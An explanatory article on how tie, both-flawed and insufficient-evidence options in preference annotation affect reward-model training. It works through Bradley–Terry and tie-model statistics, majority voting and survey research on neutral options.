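# Tie, both-flawed and insufficient-evidence options in preference annotation, and their effect on label quality

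## What a preference label records and how it trains a model

In preference annotation, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. The rater is a person or, sometimes, a language model, and the recorded judgment is called a preference label. Developers of language models use these labels to train a model toward the answers people favor and to rank finished models against each other. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of a single human label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

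The simplest form is a forced choice, in which the rater must press one of two buttons, one for each answer. It always yields a decisive label, meaning one that names a winner. But the rater may have no winner in mind, because the answers are about equal, both bad, or about something the rater knows nothing of. Forms with more options have existed since the modern version of the method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had raters compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one or two seconds long. Raters could pick a winner, mark the clips as equally good, or say that no comparison was possible.

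### From the rater's screen to a training step

In an invented example, someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives three to four days in a closed container, and answer B gives two weeks. The rater knows that two weeks is unsafe and picks A. The developer usually stores only the text of the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer. This record omits the rater's reason and how far apart the two answers were. Some forms collect grades such as "much better" and "slightly better", but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers have often reduced these to a winner and a loser before training.

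A reward model then learns from many thousands of such records. It is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The score of A minus the score of B is the margin, m, which some papers call preference strength. To get from a margin to a probability, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

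A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. Only differences between scores count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. The formula allows two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. Their probabilities, σ(m) and σ(−m), add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie, so a margin of 0 means only that A and B are equally likely to win. Later models add a tie as a separate outcome.

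Training makes the recorded labels more probable. Write t for the target, which is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(m, t) = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

With t = 1 the second term vanishes and −log σ(m) remains. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. The margin is 0.5, the predicted probability that A wins is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin works out to

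dL/dm = σ(m) − t

which here is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. A negative slope means that a larger margin gives a smaller loss, so the training step adjusts the model's weights to raise the score of A relative to B.

For a decisive label, σ(m) approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the slope of the loss stays negative at every margin and no finite margin is best. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If p is the probability that a rater prefers A, the margin that minimizes the loss is log(p / (1 − p)), which is infinite at p = 1. If five raters label the rice pair, and four pick A and one picks B, the best margin is log 4, about 1.4. But with a single label per pair, the only target to fit is t = 1.

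In practice, several things limit the margin. The upward push shrinks as the margin grows. The same weights score every pair, so the model cannot easily widen one margin alone, and developers commonly train a reward model for only one pass through the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. But none of these limits depends on whether the rater had a real preference, because a rater who saw no difference and chose anyway produces the same t = 1 as the rater who knew about the rice.

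The alternative is a soft label, a target t strictly between 0 and 1. *C2-DPO* (2025), a paper that treats preference training as a classification problem, describes soft labels as useful where the preference is less certain. With a soft label, the best margin is finite, because the slope of the loss is zero where σ(m) = t. That margin is about 1.4 for t = 0.8 and exactly 0 for t = 0.5. Christiano and colleagues stored the reply "equally good" as t = 0.5, with half the weight on each clip. The comparison below shows how the two kinds of target affect the same pair at different margins.

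| Margin | Predicted chance that A wins | Push on the margin when t = 1 | Push on the margin when t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | up, 0.50 | none |
| 1 | 73% | up, 0.27 | down, 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | up, 0.12 | down, 0.38 |
| 4 | 98% | up, 0.02 | down, 0.48 |

So a label with t = 0.5 can still change the model. It has no effect on a pair that the model already scores as equal, but at a margin of 4 it pushes the margin down about 27 times as hard as a decisive label pushes it up. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties still carry significant information for the reward model as long as they are not too common.

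*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same loss to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. It replaces the score with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable answer y to prompt x is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model. Everything above about targets also applies to DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair starts DPO at margin 0 with a push of one half (before the constant β). A tie with t = 0.5 therefore has no effect until other pairs have moved its margin. For soft labels there is a variant called conservative DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes as a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and the loss with the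 label flipped. The runaway margin also occurs in DPO. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that in that case the difference in reward has to go to infinity, and the language model overfits however strong the penalty for drifting from its reference.

### Four situations behind two buttons

The rice pair was the easy case because one answer is right and the other could make somebody ill. A forced choice records this well.

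Now let A say "three to four days, in a closed container" and let B say "keep it in a closed container and eat it within three or four days". A rater with two buttons will still press one, for the word order perhaps, or because A was on the left. Real datasets hold pairs like this. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, list several from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic published. In one of them a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers merely ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. Across ten reward models the mean margin for this pair was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the dataset nonetheless lists one answer as chosen. (A mean margin near zero is only indirect evidence that people would call the answers equal. The ten models learned from forced choices, and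 they could have missed something that raters saw.)

A tie is a rater's judgment that two answers are about equally good. The rater has read both and found no difference worth naming. The judgment is relative, so both answers could be good or both could be bad.

"Both flawed" is an absolute judgment that neither answer reaches an acceptable standard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on the public comparison site Arena, models a "both are bad" vote as recording that neither answer, as the voter perceived it, reached that voter's own threshold. This judgment doesn't indicate which answer is better. Suppose answer A says rice keeps for two weeks and answer B says it never spoils once it is cold. Both are bad advice, but B is worse, so a rater could truthfully report both that A is better and that both are flawed.

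The loss cannot represent the absolute part of a "both flawed" label, which is that both answers are bad. Two dreadful answers with a margin of 0 have the same loss as two excellent ones with a margin of 0, so storing the pair with t = 0.5 would train the model to score the two answers alike without marking them as bad. "Both flawed" places these two answers below others that the rater would have accepted, and none of those is in the pair. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the best language model unchanged, but that result doesn't make the label irrelevant, because the label isn't about all answers to the prompt. A label that picks one of two flawed answers can still be useful, since "chosen" means only that the answer was better than the other one shown. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models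 can still learn from well-labeled pairs in which every answer is wrong.

An "insufficient evidence" label describes the limits of the rater's knowledge, time or sources, not the quality of the answers. Suppose a tenant in Lisbon asks whether she may deduct a boiler repair from her rent. Response A says yes and cites an article of the Portuguese Civil Code, while response B says no and cites another. The rater has never studied Portuguese law and has only a few minutes. One answer may well be much better than the other, but this rater cannot tell which. A Lisbon lawyer given the same pair might be able to choose the better one.

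t = 0.5 is therefore the wrong target here, since it would train the margin toward zero on a pair whose true margin might be large. When raters could not compare a pair, Christiano and colleagues left it out of the database, so it had no influence on the reward model. An abstention, where the rater gives no judgment, adds no term to the loss, whereas a tie adds a term that is minimized when the margin is 0.

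*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) separates indifference from incomparability and traces incomparability to two sources. One is a defect in the comparison, such as incomplete data, an ambiguous request or a lapse by the rater. The other is a conflict between objectives, as when one way of driving is faster and another safer. In this framework, indifference is the most likely reply when two options are equal on every objective, and incomparability is the most likely when each is much better on a different one. According to the paper, practical systems discard both kinds of incomparable pair without distinguishing them. An insufficient-evidence option fits only missing information. More research would not help a rater who finds one answer more accurate and the other kinder, and who has no way to trade the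 two off.

### Raters who prefer opposite answers

When several raters compare the same pair of answers, they can disagree even though each has a clear preference, and no option on an individual form can record that disagreement. In one pair from the MultiPref dataset, a user asks whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Some raters want the factors laid out and others want a quick answer, so none of them would choose "tie".

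Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such splits in two datasets that have several raters per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed on the winner, unless every opinion was a tie or only a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. In the small samples they read by hand, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreements therefore came from differences in what raters wanted rather than from rater mistakes.

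A split like this differs from an agreed tie, although the loss is lowest at margin 0 in both cases. One label with t = 1 and one with t = 0 add up to twice the loss for t = 0.5. When raters agree on a tie, either answer will do for any user, but when they divide evenly, either answer will disappoint about half of them, and it may be better to ask what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues accept equal scores as one reasonable output for a divided pair. To keep the spread of opinion, which equal scores lose, they propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer.

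Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did not give equal scores to the two answers in pairs that divided raters. On pairs held out from training, the gap between the scores was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed, whether the models had trained on majority votes or on every rater's label. Keeping all the labels was therefore not enough to make the scores reflect disagreement on new pairs.

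Whether a split among raters is an error to remove depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that if raters apply the designers' standard on their behalf, disagreement is noise and a single winner is usually enough. The same can be true when raters give evidence about a plain fact, such as whether the rice is safe. If raters are there to show what a population prefers, the split is what the developer is measuring, so the developer should store the share of raters who chose each answer.

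## What statistical theory predicts when raters must pick a winner

In the simplest statistical treatment, if raters break their ties at random and the developer has plenty of labels, the fitted margins between answers come out too small. Forced choice might seem to have the opposite effect and make a model treat near-equal answers as far apart, because a forced label looks the same whether or not the rater had a real preference. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, makes a similar complaint, that the Bradley–Terry model often assigns sizeable margins to tied pairs. Such false certainty can still arise, but the lack of a tie option is not enough to cause it.

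### Two formulas with room for a tie

To work out what forcing does, one needs a model of what the same raters would have answered with a tie option in front of them. Rao and Kupper supplied one in *Ties in Paired-Comparison Experiments* (1967). They began, as Chen, Yang and colleagues recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), from the thought that a judge's perception may be too blunt for a small difference. The rater perceives the margin m between A and B with some random error. She names A if the perceived margin lies above a threshold, names B if it lies equally far below zero, and calls everything in between a tie. With the kind of random error that underlies the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives

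P(A wins) = e^m / (e^m + θ) = σ(m − log θ)

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^m) = σ(−m − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The tie parameter θ is at least 1, and log θ is the threshold. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one-half at θ = 3 and two-thirds at θ = 5.

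Davidson (1970) started elsewhere, from an axiom about choice due to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Applied to this case, it requires the odds of a win for A against a win for B to stay at e^m whether or not ties are possible, and the Rao–Kupper formula breaks that rule. Davidson kept it by giving a tie a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the weights of the two wins:

P(A wins) : P(B wins) : P(tie) = e^(m/2) : e^(−m/2) : δ

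Here δ ≥ 0 sets how common ties are. Two equally good answers tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), so δ = 4 corresponds to θ = 5.

The difference between the formulas matters when a team drops its ties. Under Davidson's formula, the remaining labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), so the team still recovers the true margins. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, the team overestimates the margins, because the threshold turns close calls into ties and dropping them leaves labels that are too lopsided. With θ = 5 and a true margin of 1, A wins with probability 0.352 and B with probability 0.069, so the margin fitted without ties is 1.64.

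Most values of θ in this literature are conventions. Chen and colleagues assume that equal answers tie half the time, which sets θ = 3, and *Reward Lightning* uses θ = 5. The worked numbers below also use θ = 5 unless noted, so they show the direction and rough size of each effect rather than a measured property of raters.

Both formulas also treat a tie as evidence that the two items are nearly equal. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) warns that statisticians developed them for contests in which near-equal players occasionally tie. In that paper's data, "neither" is the most common outcome, and it can mean either that the two items were alike or that a feature was not salient. A form with a single neutral button for ties, pairs in which both responses are bad, and pairs the rater cannot check has the same problem. The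 fitted θ would then reflect all three, though only ties relate to a perception threshold.

### What coin flips do to the margin

Liu and colleagues take raters who follow the Rao–Kupper formula and give them a form with no tie button. They assume that a rater who would have called a tie picks either answer with probability one half. A then wins with probability

q = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit settles where its predicted probability equals q, so the fitted margin is log(q / (1 − q)). Substituting the Rao–Kupper formula and simplifying gives

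fitted margin = log[ (1 + θ² + 2θe^m) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−m)) ]

If the true margin is 1, about 352 of 1,000 raters prefer A, 69 prefer B and 579 see no difference. On a two-button form, the 579 split evenly, so A gets about 642 votes and B gets 358. The fitted margin is then log(642/358), or about 0.58.

The coin flips add the same number of votes to both sides, which always pulls the ratio toward one. The fitted margin keeps the correct sign, and Liu and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.96 here. Small margins shrink the most in proportion. The fitted margin is about 56% of the true margin when the true margin is close to zero, and 77% when it is 4. An error of up to 0.96 isn't negligible, since Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of the HH-RLHF data in which 83.6% of the pairs had a mean margin between −0.6 and 2.94.

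They also checked the direction of the bias in a simulation with a known reward, where the computer assigned winners to tied pairs at random. A plain Bradley–Terry reward model misjudged the margins by more than a tie-aware one did, but the average difference was only 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. (The fine-tuning results in the same paper are a separate matter.)

Random tie-breaking therefore makes preferences look weaker than they are. It preserves the order of the answers, at least if θ is the same for every pair, so anyone who only wants a ranking loses little. The loss is greater when developers use the scores to train a language model, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a shrunken reward acts like a heavier penalty. Lowering the penalty would only partly compensate, because small margins shrink more than large ones.

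A tie button does not by itself prevent the shrinkage. If the developer stores each tie as t = 0.5 and keeps the Bradley–Terry loss, the expected loss and the margin that minimizes it are the same as with coin flips. The half label only removes the random noise that a flip adds to each pair. Counting a tie as half a win is nevertheless common. It is one of 30 configurations that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fitted to votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. Davidson's model uses half-wins too, as Firth and colleagues point out, but it also fits the total number of ties, which lets it recover the full margin.

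The table applies each treatment to the same pair, with a true margin of 1 and a tie rate of two-thirds for equal answers.

| What happens to the ties | Fitted margin if raters follow Rao–Kupper | Fitted margin if raters follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Raters flip a coin | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Developer stores t = 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Developer discards them | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Developer fits the matching tie formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |
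| Raters go with their faint impression | 1.00 | no counterpart |

The last row shows a fairly serious objection to the coin-flip assumption. In Rao and Kupper's account, a rater below the threshold still has a faint impression of which response is better. If the two-button form makes her report that impression, A wins with probability σ(1), or 73%, and the Bradley–Terry fit returns a margin of exactly 1. Forced choice would then capture information that a tie button discards. Real raters presumably choose at random in some cases and report a faint impression in others.

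Chen and colleagues derive two ways that fitting a tie formula changes the training step. Under the Rao–Kupper loss, a decisive label pushes the margin up harder than it does under the ordinary loss, by 0.83 instead of 0.50 at a margin of 0. A tie label also pulls the margin harder toward zero. At a margin of 4, its pull is 0.91, compared with 0.48 for a half label under the ordinary loss and 0.31 for a tie label under Davidson's version.

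Liu and colleagues' result assumes that raters with no preference choose at random, regardless of any feature of the answers. It also assumes that there are enough labels for chance to average out and that the developer passes on every label unchanged. False certainty appears when one of these conditions fails.

### One label per pair, and a model that can memorize it

Suppose two answers are equally good and a single rater picks the winner at random. As with any single decisive label, a larger margin in favor of the chosen answer always fits better, so no finite margin fits best. Across many such pairs the errors cancel, since about half favor each answer. A theorem about averages guarantees only this cancellation, and the error on any one pair can still grow without limit.

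*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, which gives an accurate estimate of the margin between them, but compares the first with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of picking the wrong winner, and whichever answer wins, the fitted margin is infinite. If the third answer wins, it appears infinitely better than the first, and a language model trained on that reward learns to produce it. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out here, because training toward a reward selects answers whose scores are too high.

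Zhu and colleagues cite the standard result that the fitted scores converge to the true scores as the number of comparisons grows, provided each kind of pair keeps its share of the total. They also prove that a large dataset is not enough on its own. For any number of comparisons above 500, they construct a three-answer problem in which the fitted model's expected loss on new comparisons has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount. In that problem, as in the example, one pair hardly ever comes up. Preference data for language models are close to this extreme, since most pairs of texts occur only once.

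Limited flexibility protects real reward models from noisy labels, to the extent that anything does. Because their weights are shared, they have to give similar scores to similar answers, so random labels on a thousand similar pairs average out as a thousand random labels on one pair would. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some evidence that this can work. Its experiment used noisy Bradley–Terry labels that were drawn once and held fixed throughout training, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless counterparts. The predicted scaling trend persisted, though the fit was slightly less tight, and the paper's hypothesis is that noisy labels need more samples before the noise averages out.

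*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, though with image and language-inference labels instead of preferences. The study adjusted a trained classifier's confidence by fitting only the temperature, a single number that divides all of the classifier's scores. Fitting it to one randomly drawn human label per example worked as well as fitting it to the full spread of labels. Single labels are harmless here because one number can't memorize them, but they become a problem when a model is flexible enough to fit each one.

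Developers can limit the damage without changing the rater's form. They usually make only a single pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the hard labels with the model's own softer predictions as training proceeds. For DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error around a fixed target, so that a single label has a finite best margin. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO's inventors showed in a synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where IPO does not. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* adds that for a simple log-linear model, the IPO problem reduces to ordinary linear regression. IPO limits false certainty, but it gives a coin-flipped pair the same target as a pair with an obvious winner.

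### A few raters merged by majority vote

Many teams collect three or five labels per pair and keep the majority. If three raters choose independently at random between two equally good responses, they will all agree a quarter of the time, and a filter that keeps only unanimous pairs will not remove those cases. The other three-quarters will split two to one, and the majority rule will record those as wins too.

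These accidental wins still average out over a large dataset when pairs are exactly equal, but not when they are slightly unequal, because a majority vote magnifies any lean toward one response. In the worked example with a true margin of 1, a forced label goes to A 64% of the time and the fitted margin is 0.58. The majority of three such labels goes to A 71% of the time, which gives a fitted margin of 0.88. With five raters the fitted margin is 1.11, above the true value, and with nine it is 1.48. Coin flips shrink the margin and voting inflates it, so the number of raters determines whether the fitted margin is too small or too large.

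Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have*, prove a general version for logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score. If the features are normally distributed and the raters follow the logistic formula, a model fitted to the majority vote of k labels gets the direction of the coefficients right, but their scale grows roughly with the square root of k. A model fitted to all the labels recovers both direction and scale. If the raters do not follow the assumed formula, extra labels mostly stop improving the model that uses them all, while the majority-vote model keeps estimating the direction more accurately as raters are added. A team that cares only about which answer is better could therefore reasonably prefer the majority vote, although the model's probabilities will still be too extreme.

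Majority labels can also mislead when they are used to check a classifier's calibration. Tao and colleagues built a toy dataset in which raters split 70 to 30 on one cluster of examples. Adjusting the classifier's confidence on majority labels cut its calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the raters' actual split. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about majority-vote validation sets and recommends collecting repeated labels where feasible.

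Whether the extra certainty is false depends on what the probability represents. In the example with nine raters, the majority picks A 81% of the time. That is too high as a forecast of the next user's choice, because only 64% of individual choices go to A. But if the question has a correct answer, A, and each rater independently picks it 64% of the time, then the majority is right 81% of the time and the raw vote share understates the majority's accuracy. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds the same underconfidence in majority voting on labeling tasks, and finds that more elaborate statistical aggregators are overconfident.

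Keeping the vote share as a soft label removes the inflation but still gives evenly divided raters and indifferent ones the same margin of zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each answer an average score and a spread, as Zhang and colleagues do. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. The paper proves that adding two absolute judgments per answer, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, is enough to determine them. In the experiments, the bars came from other reward models and automated judges, and the method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided raters. A "both flawed" option roughly resembles the low bar, applied to two answers at once, but the proof also requires the high bar.

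### Ties broken by habit

Everything so far has let the coin be fair. Now let two answers be exactly equal in quality, one of them longer, and let raters who see a tie pick the longer one 80% of the time. At θ = 5 each answer wins outright with probability 1/6, and the other two-thirds are ties. The longer answer's share is

1/6 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.70

and its fitted margin is log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The true margin is zero. More labels make this estimate more precise without moving it any closer to zero, and so do more raters per pair. If the developer also merges three raters by majority, the longer answer wins 78% of the time and the fitted margin grows to 1.29.

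| True margin of the longer answer over the shorter | Fitted margin, ties broken by coin flip | Fitted margin, 80% of ties to the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.30 | −0.72 |
| −1 | −0.58 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.18 |

At a true margin of −1, the shorter answer is better and raters who have a preference favor it by five to one, yet the longer answer wins 53% of the forced choices. The shorter answer has to lead by about 1.16 to win half of them. If raters without a preference flipped a coin instead, their choices would never reverse the order of the two answers.

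A reward model can also generalize from a rater's habit, such as choosing the longer answer when unsure, but not from random choices. Because length is visible in the text, a model can lower its loss on thousands of pairs at once by scoring longer answers higher. It will then do the same for new answers, including in pairs where raters would have had a clear preference. This harm occurs only when the habit follows some property of the answer. If a rater always picks the left answer when unsure but the form shuffles the sides, each answer appears on the left half the time, so the labels behave like random choices. Shuffling does not remove a length bias, because an answer's length is the same on either side.

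The 80% figure is an assumption, and so is the idea that it stays fixed. Experiments with human raters bear on whether people break ties by habit. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human raters tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. They showed no significant preference for either position. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects several studies in which raters tended to choose the longer answer, along with evidence that training amplifies a slight skew toward length in the data. These findings don't show that tie-breaking causes the preference for length. Raters may simply like longer answers, and a dataset that records only winners would look the same in either case.

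## Experiments on people: what changes when a neutral or no-opinion option is added

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have run experiments on offering or omitting a tie option, which they call the middle alternative. Their standard method is the split-ballot test, in which a random half of the sample gets a question with a neutral answer and the other half gets the same question without one. Because the split is random, a systematic difference in the answers must come from whether the neutral answer was offered.

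The effect of a neutral option on a ranking depends less on how many people choose it than on which answer they would have given without it. Suppose 100 people using a two-button form split 60 to 40 in favor of A, and 20 of them would choose a neutral answer if the form had one.

| Where the 20 neutral answers come from | Left for A | Left for B | A's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from A, 8 from B (in proportion) | 48 | 32 | 60% |
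| 10 from each side | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| All 20 from A | 40 | 40 | 50% |

In the first row, the odds of A against B are the same on both forms, as Davidson's formula requires. The second row is the coin-flip case. In the third row, all 20 people followed a habit that favored A, and their votes made up A's entire lead.

### Middle answers in opinion surveys

Presser and Schuman ran a series of these tests in 1980. They asked, for example, whether marijuana laws should become stricter or less strict, and one version of the question added "the same as now". Kalton and Schuman (1982) report in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that adding a middle answer raised the share of neutral replies by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra neutral replies came from the two sides in proportion to their size, as in the first row of the table.

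Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) ran six split-ballot tests in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*. Offering the middle option raised the neutral share by 15 to 49 points, and it also changed the balance between the sides in two of their three tests with a three-point scale. Adding a tie button may well not change win rates, but a team can't assume so.

Neither series shows whether forcing people to choose a side makes their answers worse. Someone who chooses the neutral option when it is offered may be truly neutral, and would have had to invent a preference without it. They may also lean one way and choose neutral because it is less work. The counts are the same in both cases. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers rarely have an outside record to check an opinion against, so these tests can show that the form matters but usually not which form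 is better.

Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) asked people who chose the middle option whether they leaned to one side. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) summarizes the results. Recording the leanings did not significantly improve the validity of the answers, meaning how well they correlated with related measures. Counting the leaners as mild supporters or opponents made validity worse. This makes it less likely that forced choice recovers a useful faint impression from people who would otherwise call a tie. But the study measured general attitudes, and a rater comparing two texts has more to base an impression on.

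Adding a middle answer can also make a scale less reliable. Alwin, whose work Sturgis and colleagues review, analyzed large pools of survey questions and found three-point scales less reliable than two-point scales. Five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones. He attributes the lower reliability of three-point scales to the midpoint, whose meaning people may find unclear.

### Neutral answers that hide a missing opinion

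Sturgis and colleagues then tested what people mean by a neutral answer. In spring 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or genetically modified food. Each question had five possible answers, with a "neither/nor" option in the middle. The interviewers asked anyone who chose that option whether they had an opinion that was right in the middle or no real opinion.

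On the three questions, only 16%, 13% and 25% of these people said their opinion lay in the middle. Some gave neither reason and explained themselves in their own words. After coders sorted those explanations, the share with no opinion was 79%, 84% and 69%.

Adding a separate "don't know" answer did not reduce the "neither/nor" replies when Sturgis and colleagues tested it with two of the questions on a fresh sample of 2,084 people. On the European Commission question, it raised "don't know" replies by seven points, but the increase came entirely from people who would otherwise have picked a side. The hidden "don't knows" were more common among people who claimed an interest in politics or science, and the researchers conclude that people use the middle answer to avoid admitting ignorance.

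This is a problem for preference annotation, because raters who can't judge may still choose a tie even when the form has a separate button for insufficient evidence. Raters don't face an interviewer, but they may worry that they will get less work if they are recorded as answering "can't tell". The paper's remedy is the follow-up question, which takes time. It also suggests a more exact label for the midpoint but doesn't test one. Raters who can't judge would probably find "about equally good" harder to choose than "neither", because it is a claim about both answers. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than to an average.

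### Does a "no opinion" option invite people to skip the work?

The argument for offering a "no opinion" option is that people will answer questions they know nothing about. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents gave an opinion. Kalton and Schuman report that 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was an explicit choice.

Critics of the no-opinion option argue that it mostly attracts people who have an opinion but would rather not work it out. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that takes little thought. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined nine experiments in three household surveys. The option appealed most to the people with the least education, and it was more popular late in the questionnaire and among people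 who made little effort. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. Many survey organizations have since followed the paper's advice to leave the option out.

Some older results fit that advice. In Schuman and Presser's tests, first asking respondents whether they had an opinion raised "don't know" replies by about 20 to 25 percentage points, but the split among the people who gave an opinion usually did not change significantly. If the extra "don't know" replies had replaced random answers, the split should have moved away from 50–50. The correlation between one opinion and another did sometimes change, growing stronger in one case and weaker in another.

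Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test with 4,810 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers also hire people to rate language-model answers. Participants said whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies, and a random half also saw a "don't know" option. Both groups could skip any question.

People without a "don't know" option were allowed to skip questions, but skipped only 10 of 19,240. People with the option answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times (15%), so permission to skip clearly does not replace a visible button. Use of the option varied by topic, from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax. Offering the option also raised the confidence of those who took a side, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax.

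The option had much less effect on the balance between the two sides. Across the eight questions, it moved the balance about one percentage point further from an even split, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The largest shift was three points, on vaccine mandates. Average support without the option was 67.3%, and adding one point raises the margin from 0.72 to 0.77. This correction is far smaller than in the worked example for coin flips, where forcing a choice cut the margin from 1 to 0.58, mainly because 58% of the raters in that example saw no difference, while only 15% of the survey answers were "don't know".

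The effect was larger than average among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked everyone five factual questions and looked separately at those who got none or one right. On the estate tax, these people split almost evenly when they had to choose. With the option, 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax and 61% did not. Adding the option shifted their answers by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill. On those two questions, forcing a choice also reversed which group appeared more supportive, the well informed or the poorly informed. Well-informed people answered much the same with or without the option.

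On three other questions, poorly informed respondents did not move in the expected direction. The paper suggests that some may have had an opinion but saved effort by not giving it, or may have used a rule of thumb when they had to choose. The second explanation would be similar to a rater picking the longer answer when unsure.

The paper estimates from these shifts that 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" guess at random when forced to choose, while the rest have a real preference. The estimate is 73% among the poorly informed and 4% among the well informed. So both sides of the old dispute are partly right, and which effect is larger seems to depend on how much people know.

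The 37% depends on Elkjær and Wlezien's assumption that people who use "don't know" to save effort have, on average, the same preferences as people who take a side. If the "don't know" group leans more weakly, removing them makes the remaining answers more lopsided, even if nobody guessed. Rao and Kupper's formula predicts the same effect when a team drops its ties. A shift away from 50–50 therefore doesn't prove guessing, and the true share of guesses could be lower than 37%.

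### Two samples from the same bag

Taste researchers can identify false preferences by serving people the same product, such as chips, twice and asking which sample is better. The identical pair acts as a placebo because nobody can truly prefer either sample, so any stated preference is false.

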